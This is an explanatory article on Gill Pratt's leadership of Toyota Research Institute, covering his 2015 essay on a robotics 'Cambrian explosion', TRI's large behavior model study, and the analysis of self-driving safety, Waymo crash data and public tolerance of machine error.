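# Gill Pratt's leadership of Toyota Research Institute and public statements on AI

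## Gill Pratt's career and the 2015 essay on explosive growth in robotics

Gill Pratt is a roboticist and the founding chief executive of Toyota Research Institute (TRI), Toyota's US research company for artificial intelligence (AI), robotics, driving and materials. He earned his degrees at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), later directed its Leg Lab, and became a founding professor at Franklin W. Olin College of Engineering. From January 2010 to August 2015 he managed research programmes at DARPA, the US defence research agency. There he designed and ran the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest for disaster-response robots, from 2012 to 2015. In its final year, robots drove a car, turned a valve and climbed stairs for $3.5 million in prizes.

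Toyota took Pratt on as an adviser in September 2015 and announced the Toyota Research Institute (TRI) two months later, with an initial $1 billion in funding. Pratt set out four aims for TRI in a January 2016 speech, which TRI published as *TRI CEO Dr. Gill Pratt presents at the 2016 CES*. The institute would work towards a car that cannot cause a crash whatever its driver does, make car travel possible for people who cannot drive, develop machines that help people move around indoors, and use machine learning to find new materials.

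Toyota's biography page, *Dr. Gill Pratt*, still listed Pratt as TRI's chief executive in August 2026. He has also been chief scientist of Toyota Motor Corporation since June 2020, according to his curriculum vitae from Toyota, *履歴書* (2023).

### The argument of the essay

In the summer of 2015, shortly before he left DARPA, Pratt published *Is a Cambrian Explosion Coming for Robotics?* (Pratt, 2015) in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. He explained why robots might soon grow very quickly in variety and ability. The engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* republished the essay.

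The title refers to a short period about half a billion years ago in which animal life diversified very fast. Biologists have many theories of the cause. The one Pratt took up is that animals evolved vision, which made them far better at hunting and at finding mates. The analogy is that one new ability can set off rapid change when the other conditions are already in place. For robotics, Pratt listed eight technical conditions:

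- the computing performance of individual machines
- tools for designing electromechanical parts and for manufacturing them under computer control
- storage of electrical energy
- the power efficiency of electronics
- local wireless communication
- the scale and speed of the internet
- the amount of data stored worldwide
- the world's total computing power

Pratt described five of these as growing exponentially, and all five concern computing, data or communication. He claimed only improvement for the three that bear most on a robot's body and power supply (design tools, batteries and efficient electronics). Lithium batteries still fall short of fuels such as petrol, sugar and fat, according to *Eight Reasons Why Robotics Stands on the Verge of Major Developments*, the Futurium museum's guide to the essay.

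Steady progress in eight technologies would bring steady progress in robots. Pratt argued that explosive growth could come from adding two newer technologies, deep learning and cloud robotics, which could reinforce each other in what he called a virtuous cycle. Deep learning trains large neural networks on very many examples so that they can handle new cases. Cloud robotics shares what one robot learns with all the others over a network. More robots would gather more experience, which would make every robot more capable. More capable robots would have more uses, so their numbers would grow.

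Pratt described cloud robotics as a combination of four ideas. The first is memory-based autonomy. Engineers had traditionally written separate routines for perception, planning and control, each for particular circumstances. Pratt proposed that a robot could instead search a huge store of past experiences for one that resembles its present situation, and use the match to guide its response. The other three ideas are ways to fill the store. Robots can share experience at high speed, learn from imagination by simulating situations that no robot has yet met, and learn from people.

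Pratt calculated how much faster robots can share experience than people can. People communicate at about 10 bits a second, while robots can communicate at more than a gigabit (10⁹ bits) a second, which is about 100 million times faster. The human figure is sound. Someone who routinely wins at twenty questions picks out one item from about a million (2²⁰) that the other player could have thought of in a few seconds. That is 20 bits over a few seconds, and measurements of human perception and action give a similar rate.

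Suppose a robot records one gigabyte of data while it learns to open a door. A second robot can download the recording in eight seconds. At 10 bits a second, the same transfer would take about 25 years.

However, the ratio compares only copying speeds, and a robot that has copied a recording has not yet learned from it. People can communicate at 10 bits a second because listeners use what they already know to interpret short instructions, whereas much of a gigabyte of camera footage may be useless to the robot that receives it. Somebody also has to produce the experience before robots can share it, and producing it has turned out to be slower than sharing it.

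### Jobs, wages and the missing date

Pratt also considered how such an explosion would affect work. Capable robots could replace many workers very quickly, and an economy that meets demand for goods and services with robots might need little more labour. In *What a Robot 'Cambrian Explosion' Means*, Hsu reports the comparison with today's music business, where a few very talented people earn "superstar wages" and the rest earn little.

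Pratt nonetheless welcomed the change and suggested some remedies. People may go on paying more for human work, as they do for handmade goods and live concerts. Everyone might own a robot and live on what it earns, which would require some initial plan for distributing "robot capital". People might also sell information about their personal preferences, which they now give to advertisers for free, as Siegel (2015) pointed out in *Gill Pratt*.

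These remedies seem weaker than the diagnosis. Concerts are a superstar market too, so a taste for live performance might not reduce the inequality. Shared ownership of robots requires a political decision and won't result from technology alone. Advertisers pay far less for a person's data than an employer pays for a person's work, so selling preferences would have to pay much more before it could replace a wage.

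Pratt declined to say when any of this would happen. "The timing of tipping points is hard to predict," he wrote, in a passage that Hsu quotes. The essay's forecast is hard to refute because it has no date, but experimenters can test its proposed mechanism by checking whether pooled experience makes robots learn faster.

### From shared experience to large behavior models

Google Research published early results of this kind in October 2016, in *How Robots Can Acquire New Skills from Their Shared Experience*. In three experiments, robots that shared their experiences learned more quickly. The researchers stressed how much data robots can collect together. They explained in IEEE Spectrum's *Google Wants Robots to Acquire New Skills by Learning From Each Other* that deep learning needs a lot of data. ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, uses over 1.5 million labelled pictures. A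 single robot might gather that many examples in a few years, and a group of robots in a few weeks.

Pratt's cycle also requires that experience with one task help with others. Otherwise, robots would have to learn each new task from scratch, no matter how many of them shared their data.

TRI has since put this to a careful test, using a method called diffusion policy. A policy, in robotics, is the rule that turns what a robot senses into what it does next. Chi, Xu, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Policy*, borrowed a technique from image generators. The computer starts with a random sequence of movements and cleans it up in a series of small steps. At each step a neural network looks at the current observations O and the current noisy movements Aₖ, and estimates the noise ε that remains. The computer then subtracts some of it:

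Aₖ₋₁ = α(Aₖ − γ · ε(O, Aₖ, k))

Here k counts down to zero, and α and γ come from a fixed schedule. To train the network, researchers add a known amount of noise to a movement that a person has demonstrated, and the network learns to predict that noise.

The method works well for tasks that have several right answers. If half the demonstrators pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a network that learns the average will steer straight into it. A diffusion policy starts from fresh noise each time and settles on one side. Chi and colleagues found that it outperformed the best earlier methods by an average of 46.9% across 15 tasks from four sets of standard tests.

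A large behavior model is one neural network trained on many robot tasks. TRI's version takes in camera images, the positions of two robot arms and a written instruction, then predicts the next 16 steps of movement. The robot carries out eight of them, which takes 0.8 seconds, before the model predicts again.

### What TRI's 2025 study found

The TRI LBM Team (2025), in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, trained such models on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations. TRI collected 545 of those hours itself, over 532 tasks, and took the rest from data that other laboratories had published. The team then finetuned the general model, training it further on a single task, and compared it with a network of the same design trained only on that task.

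As in a drug trial, an evaluator ran all the competing networks in random order without knowing which was which, and did this for each starting arrangement of objects. Between runs, the evaluator put the objects back by matching the camera view to a reference image. Each network had 50 attempts per task on real robots and about 200 in simulation, totaling 1,800 real and more than 47,000 simulated trials. Other staff rechecked about 27% of the real trials and disagreed with the recorded success or failure in 2.3% of those.

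Some tasks were long, so the team counted completed steps as well as outright successes. In one, the robot had to core an apple, take a knife from a crock and unsheathe it, slice the apple, wipe the knife and put it away. The team also repeated many tests under changed conditions, such as new lighting or unfamiliar objects. The table shows the number of tasks on which the finetuned general model beat the single-task network by a statistically clear margin.

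| Tasks | Measure | Usual conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 familiar tasks, simulated | Success | 3 | 10 |
| 5 new long tasks, simulated | Success | 3 | 1 |
| 5 new long tasks, simulated | Steps completed | 4 | 4 |
| 5 new long tasks, real robots | Success | 2 | Not tested |
| 5 new long tasks, real robots | Steps completed | 4 | Not tested |

Most of the remaining comparisons had no clear winner. The single-task network won on one of the familiar simulated tasks under each set of conditions.

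Overall, the TRI team found that training on many tasks let the general model match a network trained from scratch with three to five times less data for the new task. The clearest case on a real robot was setting a breakfast table, for which the team had 229 demonstrations, according to the raw results it released as *Data from: A careful examination of large behavior models* (2026). The general model, finetuned on only 15% of them (about 34), completed more of the task than the single-task network trained on all 229, which never finished the task in 50 attempts.

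In Toyota Research Institute's *Toyota joins race for humanoid robot workers*, Pratt told Automotive News that nobody hand-codes how the system should treat its sensor data, and that it combines parts of the skills it has learned to handle situations unlike those in its training. The first row of the table bears on the second claim, since the general model's lead widened from 3 tasks to 10 when conditions changed. But the changes were mostly to how the scene looked, so the novelty was modest.

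Another result is closer to cloud robotics. The team compared a model pretrained only on TRI's data with one also pretrained on other laboratories' data from different robots. The second model did better on new tasks, most clearly when it had few demonstrations of the task. So data from one robot can help train another with a different body. Boston Dynamics has applied the same idea to its humanoid robot Atlas, combining TRI's data with data from Atlas and from a test stand that has only the robot's upper body.

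The general model was much less impressive without finetuning. It matched the single-task network in five of eight comparisons on real robots and did worse in the other three. The team suspects that the model's small language component made it unreliable at following instructions, and later found that a coding error had scaled some of the training data wrongly. The team's statistics account for chance variation in the trials but not in training, so a second model trained the same way might score differently. The team also set the difficulty so that robots would succeed about half the time, which makes the results useful for comparing the methods but weak evidence of how close either is to doing useful work.

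Performance rose smoothly as the team added training data, with no sudden jumps at the scales it tried. This is compatible with an explosion in the sense of very fast growth, if the data grows fast, but it is not evidence of a tipping point in ability.

The supply of data is the larger obstacle. In Pratt's cycle, robots gather experience as they work. At TRI, people produced it by steering robots remotely or performing tasks with handheld grippers. TRI's 64,262 demonstrations took 545 hours, or about half a minute each. Robots can copy these recordings at a gigabit a second, but people still have to make them in real time. The study confirms that shared experience is useful, but leaves open whether robots can generate enough of it themselves to keep the cycle going.

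### Pratt's view in 2026

Pratt returned to the subject in an interview with IEEE Spectrum in April 2026. According to TRI's summary, *Humanoid Robots Hit a Turning Point as Their Brains Catch Up*, he credited recent progress to better AI "brains" and warned about reasoning, shortages of data and cycles of hype. He thinks the brains of humanoid robots have changed since the Robotics Challenge but their bodies have not. This somewhat understates the changes in hardware, since engineers have replaced Atlas's hydraulics with electric motors, but it fits his 2015 list, in which the technologies he called exponential were the ones that serve the brain.

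Pratt is more sceptical about what the new robot brains can do. He borrows a distinction from psychology between system one, which is fast pattern matching, and system two, which is slow reasoning in which one imagines the outcomes of an action before taking it. He argues that robots and language models still have only system one.

This updates two of the essay's four ideas, learning from people and learning from imagination. The TRI study shows that learning from people has worked, but Pratt says learning from imagination is missing. TRI's training data gives his view some support. Only 45 of the 1,700 hours came from simulation, and people supplied the demonstrations there too. The team used simulation mainly to test its models.

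The 2015 essay was about practising in simulation beforehand, and engineers now routinely train legged robots to walk that way. The idea has since shifted to system two, which involves imagining consequences at the moment of decision and is harder to build.

Pratt's scepticism rules out more or less depending on what he means by pattern matching. If he means finding a stored answer to a similar question, as in the memory-based autonomy of 2015, the description does not fit even TRI's own robots, because a diffusion policy generates each movement from noise instead of looking up a recording. If he means that the models use associations learned from examples, the description fits, but "only matching patterns" then describes how the models work without limiting what they can achieve. Much of the disagreement over the word "reasoning" comes from switching between these two meanings.

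Pratt's claim holds up better if it is limited to robots. In mathematics, a computer can check each step, and a wrong step only wastes time. A robot with a plate slipping from its gripper has no such checker and only a fraction of a second to act. To reason in Pratt's sense, it would have to predict how the plate will move, quickly and accurately enough for the prediction to be useful. TRI's large behavior model predicts only the robot's next movements, not how they will affect the plate.

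Pratt also thinks that humanoid robots are near a peak of hype. The number of firms that keep paying for humanoids after their trials end would be a better test of this than success rates. Success rates cannot settle the question, because investors and customers can expect too much even from a technology that is improving quickly.

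## The limits of full self-driving: calculations, attention experiments and road records

Pratt had given a similar warning about hype over self-driving cars in January 2017. He told an audience at CES, the technology trade show in Las Vegas, that nobody in the car or computer industries was "close to achieving true level 5 autonomy". The levels come from a scale by SAE International, an engineering body, that ranks cars by how much of the driving they do. Pratt explained four of them in the speech, which appears in Toyota Research Institute's *TRI CEO Dr. Gill Pratt presents at the 2017 CES* (2017).

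| Level | What the car does | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Drives anywhere, at any time, in any traffic or weather | Nothing |
| 4 | Drives by itself within limits of place, speed, time of day or weather | Nothing, within those limits |
| 3 | Drives by itself, but may ask a person to take over | Take over after a warning; no need to watch the road |
| 2 | Steers and controls its speed | Watch the road constantly and take over within a second or two |

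Pratt told Ackerman in *Toyota's Gill Pratt on Self-Driving Cars and the Reality of Full Autonomy* that Level 4 covers everything from a car that runs in its own empty lane, much like a train, to one that can cross Rome in the rain in the worst traffic of the year. He advised people who hear the phrase "full autonomy" to ask where, when and in what weather.

Pratt described level 5 more strictly than SAE, which requires a car to cope only with conditions that a competent human driver could manage. His claim holds under either definition. Level 5 cars still did not exist in July 2026, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), in which the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, summarises its own study.

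### The trillion-mile calculation

Pratt had explained why full autonomy was so far off at CES a year earlier, in 2016. Toyota sells about 10 million vehicles a year and each lasts about 10 years, so about 100 million are in use. Each travels about 10,000 miles a year:

100 million vehicles × 10,000 miles = 1 trillion miles a year

Developers had tested their self-driving cars over millions of miles. In a speech published by Toyota Research Institute, Pratt concluded that full autonomy needed reliability "a million times better".

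This conclusion also depends on a premise that Pratt supplied that April in Toyota Research Institute's *TRI CEO Dr. Gill Pratt Delivers Keynote at 2016 GPU Technology Conference* (2016). He argued that a few defects that cause accidents each year can threaten a carmaker's existence. He therefore asked whether anyone could build a car that would make only "a handful, if not fewer, mistakes" causing injury or death in a trillion miles.

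That would be far safer than human driving. Pratt noted in Ride AI's *Developing Intelligent Machines for a Human-Centric Future* (2025) that Americans drive about 100 million miles for each road death. At that rate, a trillion miles would bring about 10,000 deaths, so a car that caused five over the same distance would be 2,000 times safer. The comparison is rough because the human figure counts all road deaths, while Pratt's standard counts only those caused by the car's mistakes, but the gap would be very large even after adjusting for this.

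A fleet's yearly mileage measures a company's exposure well, but it is a poor standard for the safety of one design. By Pratt's reasoning, a carmaker a hundredth of Toyota's size could also allow itself a handful of mistakes a year, even though its passengers would face a hundred times the risk per mile. Toyota's trillion miles also cover many models in many countries, and no company would put one untried design into all of them at once.

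Thinking about the whole fleet still has some merit, because one person's bad habit affects one car, whereas a fault in a program affects every car that runs it until the company corrects it. There is also a real commercial danger. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) points out that Uber and Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, each closed their driverless programmes after one notorious crash.

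### Why road tests are not enough

To show with 95% confidence that its cars are at least as safe as US drivers, a company would have to drive them about 300 million miles without a death. If a car's true death rate is r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without a death is about e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn reaches 3.

The RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, did this calculation in *Driving to Safety* (2016) with a slightly higher death rate and got 275 million miles. RAND estimated that measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, because it requires data on nearly 100 deaths.

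It would take even longer to show that a car meets Pratt's standard of no more than five deaths in a trillion miles. A company would have to drive 600 billion miles without a death. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, has reported driving over 4 million miles a week. At 4 million a week, it would need almost 3,000 years.

Most driving is so easy that people can do it while daydreaming, Pratt told Ackerman, so a large number of test miles may contain very little evidence about the situations that matter. If one mile in a million were hard, a million-mile test would include about one such mile, while Toyota's customers would drive a million of them every year.

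Pratt therefore wanted to simulate the hard miles. Engineers can replay old recordings to check that new software has not brought back old faults, and can stage events that would be too dangerous on a real road, such as meeting an enraged driver. But a simulator may leave out exactly what would have caused a crash. Pratt quoted the roboticist Rodney Brooks's remark that "simulations are doomed to succeed", and said TRI used physical tests to check its simulator.

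Pratt also hoped for help from formal methods, which prove mathematically that a program behaves correctly under stated conditions. A proof covers every case within those conditions, including those that no test has tried. But it is hard to write down conditions that cover everything a camera might see on a road. He said such proofs were still very difficult, and TRI was looking at ways to combine them with simulation.

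### Handing control back to a person

Pratt thought level 3 could be as difficult as level 4 because the car may have to hand control to a person when it cannot handle a situation. At 65 miles per hour a car travels about 95 feet a second, which he rounded to 100. To give the driver 15 seconds' warning, the car must recognise trouble about 1,500 feet, or five football fields, ahead. It must also never miss a situation that calls for a handover, since the driver may be reading.

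A car that could stop by itself would need much less distance, about 200 feet from 65 miles per hour with hard braking. But Pratt pointed out that some highways and tunnels have nowhere to pull over, and stopping in a traffic lane is dangerous. A car that could always reach a safe place without help would already do most of what level 4 requires, which is a good reason to accept Pratt's comparison. Level 3 cars were still very rare in 2026, according to IIHS, while thousands of level 4 cars were in service.

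Experiments suggest that allowing drivers 15 seconds to take over is cautious but not absurd. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton tested 26 drivers in a simulator for *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017). When there was no emergency, the drivers typically took about 5 or 6 seconds to resume control, but times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds, and a safe system has to allow for the slowest drivers. These times may also understate how long drivers need, because a person can grip the wheel before understanding the traffic.

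At Level 2, by contrast, there may be no alarm, because the driver has to notice what the car has missed. Pratt drew on a 1948 experiment by the psychologist Norman Mackworth, who wanted to know why wartime radar operators became less effective during a shift. Volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank dial, one step a second, for two hours. They had to respond whenever it jumped two steps, which it did 12 times every half-hour.

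Observers in Mackworth's experiment missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour, 26% in the second and 28% in the last. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Pratt told his audience that performance falls in proportion to the time spent watching, but most of the loss in the experiment came within the first hour. Drivers may therefore be affected even on fairly short trips.

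Driving is more varied than watching a dial, so the percentages do not apply to it directly. Pratt suggested that mild secondary tasks might keep drivers alert, citing long-haul truck drivers, who talk on two-way radios and have good safety records. This is weak evidence, since truck drivers also have more training and practice than most people. Pratt acknowledged that experts disagreed about the idea.

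### The over-trust paradox

Drivers may also stop watching because they think the car no longer needs them. Pratt called this over-trust, and worried that it would get worse as cars improved. His example was a car that needs help once every 200,000 miles. Someone who keeps each car for 100,000 miles would have to take over once in every two cars, probably after years without doing so, and would be quite unprepared.

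Some experimental evidence supports Pratt's view that practice matters. Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues compared 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (2019) and found that drivers took over faster if they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. But no experiment can reproduce 20 years of uneventful driving, and volunteers in a simulator usually expect something to happen.

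A car may become safer overall even if each handover becomes more dangerous. Its crash rate from handovers is the number of handovers per mile multiplied by the share that end in a crash. If a car hands over every 1,000 miles and one handover in 1,000 ends in a crash, handovers cause one crash per million miles. If an improved car hands over every 200,000 miles and one handover in ten ends in a crash, each handover is 100 times as dangerous, but the rate falls to one crash per 2 million miles. If half of the improved car's handovers end in a crash, the rate is one per 400,000 miles, making it less safe than the original.

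Pratt's paradox is possible, but whether it occurs depends on how fast drivers' readiness to take over declines. The available experiments do not measure this over the distances that matter. Level 4 avoids the problem by never relying on a passenger to take over, which is one reason some companies decided to skip levels 2 and 3.

### The 2017 forecasts

In the 2017 speech, Pratt said it was likely that "a number of manufacturers" would have level 4 cars operating in specific places within a decade, probably as part of ride services. He also expected it to take decades before a significant share of US cars were level 4 or above.

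The first forecast has largely come true. Waymo's service was open to the public in 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). By October it had 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*). In California alone, it completed about 1.53 million driverless rides in September (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

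Pratt was less accurate about who would deploy self-driving cars. Waymo is a technology company that fits its system to other firms' vehicles. Amazon's Zoox, which launched in Las Vegas according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, builds its own vehicle but is not a traditional carmaker either. General Motors did deploy self-driving cars through Cruise, but then gave up.

The second forecast is still on course. Americans own roughly 280 million cars and trucks, and Waymo's fleet is less than 0.002% of that total. The company reportedly plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*), about a fivefold increase in 14 months. If Waymo kept up this pace, its fleet would reach a tenth of all US vehicles about five years later. Factories, permits and demand will probably slow its growth long before then, but the calculation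 shows how much Pratt's forecast of "decades" depends on that slowdown.

### How safe robotaxis have been

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver across five metropolitan areas by June 2026. Waymo compares its crashes with those of people driving in the same areas. Its cars were in about three crashes that caused a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate. They were also in 82% fewer crashes that caused any injury.

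These are Waymo's own figures, and they depend on some choices it made. About 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the human crash rate to account for them. Without that adjustment, the 82% would be about 74%.

Teoh and colleagues at the insurers' institute adjusted the driverless crash counts rather than the human ones. They read the accounts of crashes involving driverless systems from July 2021 to December 2024 and kept only those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Two of the three researchers had to agree on each classification, and they discussed the remaining cases until they agreed. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

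| Area | IIHS: police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024 | Waymo: injury crashes, to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All areas studied | 68% fewer | 82% fewer |
| Phoenix | 76% fewer | 71% fewer |
| San Francisco | 35% fewer | 90% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 71% fewer | 65% fewer |
| Austin | 4% more | 84% fewer |

The two columns measure different things, and the institute had little data from Austin. For injury crashes alone, the institute found an 81% reduction, almost the same as Waymo's. Because the two studies corrected for unreported crashes in opposite ways, their agreement is good evidence that the reduction is real.

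Empty cars can explain only a small part of Waymo's lower injury rate. Hubbard found that Waymo's cars carry no passenger for nearly half their miles, which leaves nobody inside to injure. But airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car, and Waymo's cars were in 82% fewer crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle.

The comparison is with average human drivers, some of whom are drunk or half asleep, so a sober and attentive driver would be harder to beat. It excludes freeways and covers only cities with little snow. Waymo considers its mileage too small to compare deaths separately, which fits RAND's calculation. Other robotaxi companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

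All this supports level 4 in the places where Waymo operates. It provides little evidence about level 5 because, as Pratt said in 2016, the excluded conditions account for many of the difficult miles.

### Remote helpers and Pratt's later view

By April 2025 Pratt was more optimistic. He told the Ride AI conference that he had joined Toyota at the peak of a hype cycle, in which inflated expectations give way to disillusionment and then steady progress. He thought driverless cars were now close to the stage of steady progress. He also cited Amara's law, that people overestimate technological change in the short term and underestimate it in the long term.

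Both ideas are vague enough to fit almost any technology that eventually succeeds. Pratt's technical explanation was more informative. He said the hardest part had been predicting what pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers would do, and that cars were at last learning to do it. Waymo's record fits this explanation in two situations where a driver has to anticipate other people. Its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and 93% fewer with pedestrians, than expected from the human rate.

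Pratt's view of remote helpers has changed more. In 2017 he told Ackerman that remote help could fail if the internet went down, hackers interfered or a natural disaster struck. His main concern was that someone in a call centre would suddenly have to understand an unfamiliar situation, which he said people do badly. He did not say remote help was impossible. In April 2026 he told IEEE Spectrum that driverless cars were "good enough" because people back them up.

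Waymo avoids much of the difficulty Pratt foresaw because its human helpers do not have to take the controls within seconds. According to Waymo, a car in an unusual situation can request information from a person, but its own software remains responsible for the driving.

Pratt's concern about disasters was better founded. When a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent a surge of requests for confirmation, and some stood still in the road while they waited.

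Pratt still does not think cars can drive entirely without human help, which is consistent with his view that machines lack slow, deliberate reasoning. Waymo's crash figures cannot show whether he is right, because they cover cars and human helpers working together and do not include how often the cars request help. If requests per mile fell steadily while crash rates stayed low, that would be good evidence that the cars were relying less on people.

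## Public tolerance of machine error: surveys, experiments and accidents

Self-driving cars may need more than a low crash rate to win public acceptance. In his January 2017 speech at CES, Pratt asked, "How safe is safe enough?" About 35,000 people had died on US roads the year before in vehicles with human drivers. Pratt doubted that Americans would accept the same number of deaths from machines, even in return for more convenience and less traffic. He then asked whether they would accept machines that were twice as safe, with 17,500 deaths a year.

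Pratt left the second question open in the Toyota Research Institute transcript, but said people had historically shown "nearly zero-tolerance" for injury or death from flaws in a machine. He was firmer in GoAuto's *Robot cars ‘not even close’* (2017), saying that halving the deaths was "unlikely to be good enough".

Pratt gave Ackerman two reasons. When a human driver crashes, other people can imagine making the same mistake, but he worried that they would not empathize with a machine in the same way and would expect it to be perfect. He also pointed out that people fear plane crashes more than car crashes, although flying is much safer per mile.

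The comparison with planes does not support the point about empathy. Passengers are afraid even though human pilots fly the planes, so the fear must have other sources, such as news coverage or lack of control. People also keep flying despite the fear.

Pratt predicted that people would hold machines to a much higher standard than human drivers. He conceded that this was not rational, agreeing "from a rational point of view" when Ackerman argued that society should use self-driving cars even if they were only 1% safer. He thought that government and everyone affected should set the standard, because "it's not our role as technologists" to do so. Surveys and accidents can test his prediction, but they cannot settle whether the higher standard is rational or who should set it.

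Pratt may have conceded too much. A careful driver who switched to a car only slightly safer than the average human could be in more danger. The safety engineer Koopman also argues in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that reducing total harm is "only the starting point". Total deaths could fall while deaths rose among one group, such as children crossing the road to a school bus. Some of the public's extra demands are therefore reasonable, which strengthens the case for giving the public a say.

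### Explaining a crash

A government can enforce a safety standard only if it can check what the cars are doing. In his 2016 CES speech, published by Toyota Research Institute (TRI), Pratt said that machines with the power to make decisions must be open to audit. "We can't trust what we don't understand," he said. TRI funded "The Car Can Explain", an MIT project led by Gerald Sussman that aimed to make cars explain clearly what they had done and why.

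Pratt expected self-driving cars to keep very precise logs of their crashes, but a log records only the order of events. It might show that the car's neural network labelled a pedestrian as a bicycle and that the car did not brake. To find the cause, engineers must also know whether the car would have braked if the label had been right. They can test this by replaying the log with the label corrected, but the replay doesn't explain why the network chose the wrong label. That choice came from millions of learned numbers, and no single number explains it.

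The same test could help check a car's own explanations. For example, a car's explanation for failing to brake might be that it misclassified a person as a bicycle. If the car still doesn't brake in a replay with the label corrected, that explanation is wrong.

Pratt also doubted that fixing faults one at a time would be enough, and compared it to plugging leaks in a very big dam. Waymo had this difficulty in Austin, where its cars illegally passed stopped school buses. Five of the violations came after the company said it had updated its software to fix the problem, according to FreightWaves' *Why Robotaxis Keep Failing While AV Trucks Take the Slow Road*.

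### How safe people say a self-driving car must be

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, put a version of Pratt's question to 499 people. The respondents lived in the Chinese city of Tianjin and judged various death rates on a four-step scale from "never accept" to "fully accept", according to CleanTechnica's *Autonomous Cars* (2018). Some judged self-driving cars and others judged cars with human drivers. The researchers then fitted a curve of this kind to each group's answers:

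acceptance rate = a − b · log(death rate)

Here a and b are constants that differ between the two groups. The researchers found the death rates at which both groups were equally accepting, and from these estimated that self-driving cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones to be tolerable. Half the respondents hoped for a risk about 100 times lower than today's.

With Pratt's 35,000 deaths a year as the baseline, self-driving cars that were four to five times as safe would still result in 7,000 to 8,750 deaths a year, and cars that were 100 times as safe would result in 350. His figure of 17,500 would be too high by either standard, as he expected. But people who would tolerate 7,000 deaths are far from having zero tolerance. The estimate is also rough, because it comes from a single survey that the research team called "not conclusive" in an interview, *Self-Driving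 Cars Can’t Eliminate All Accidents So How Safe is Safe Enough?*

*How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) reports two representative surveys and an online experiment with Americans. In one survey, 1,745 people chose the lowest level of safety at which they would accept a ride, about half for a self-driving car and half for a human Uber or Lyft driver. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that avoided 10% of the accidents that average drivers have.

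Part of the explanation is that people overrate their own driving. The median respondent thought 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. Those who rated their own driving more highly also demanded more from a self-driving car.

The experiment, with 1,925 participants, measures the double standard better. On average, participants wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers, and a human driver to be safer than 68%. They were strict with human drivers too, and the 11-point gap is much smaller than Pratt's "nearly zero-tolerance" implies.

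The researchers also told half the participants that most people overrate their own driving. Those participants rated themselves 12 points lower and demanded less of human drivers, but their demands of self-driving cars did not clearly change. This suggests that correcting people's overconfidence would not be enough to make them accept the cars. The experiment ran in May 2018, two months after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, so the figure for self-driving cars may be unusually high.

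None of these answers can show what people will actually do. Most respondents were imagining a car they had never ridden in, and refusing a ride had no consequences for them. Shariff and colleagues acknowledge that real behaviour could differ substantially, and note that passengers often relax quickly once inside a self-driving car.

Robotaxi ridership has grown even though most Americans still say they are afraid to ride in a self-driving car. Surveys by the American Automobile Association (AAA) found that the share who were afraid rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% in April 2018, after the Uber death. In early 2025 it was still about 61%, and only 13% of drivers said they would trust such a car. Yet by 2026 Waymo was giving about 500,000 paid rides a week, according to The Dallas Express' *Waymo’s Robotaxi Problem Is Getting Harder To Ignore* (2026). A willing minority is enough to fill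 the cars, so high ridership does not show that pedestrians and other drivers accept the risk.

### Who gets the blame

Awad, Levine and their colleagues (2020) tested something close to Pratt's claim about empathy, in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*. Participants read about a car that had killed a pedestrian. Some cars had a single driver, human or machine, while others had a main driver and a backup who could take over. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each driver was to blame and how much each had caused the death.

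The table shows the average ratings for drivers who made a mistake. The ratings come from two studies, with 786 and 779 US participants, in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), an early version of the paper. In the first three rows, only one driver made a mistake, and the two columns come from separate versions of the story.

| Mistake | Blame on the human | Blame on the machine |
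|---|---|---|
| A sole driver fails to avoid the pedestrian | 76 | 76 |
| A sole driver swerves into the pedestrian | 85 | 81 |
| A backup driver wrongly takes over and hits the pedestrian | 87 | 84 |
| Human main driver and machine backup both fail to act | 78 | 53 |
| Machine main driver and human backup both fail to act | 73 | 57 |

When only one driver made a mistake, people blamed a machine about as much as a human, which counts against the idea that a lack of empathy makes them harsher towards machines. When both drivers made a mistake, they blamed the machine less than the human. The size of this effect is uncertain, since it was about 17 points in the first two studies but less than 3 in the largest, which had 2,000 participants.

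Pratt could be right that a carmaker faces more danger from machine error, even if people judge human and machine crashes equally harshly. Thousands of drivers share the blame for human crashes, while one company takes the blame for every crash its software causes.

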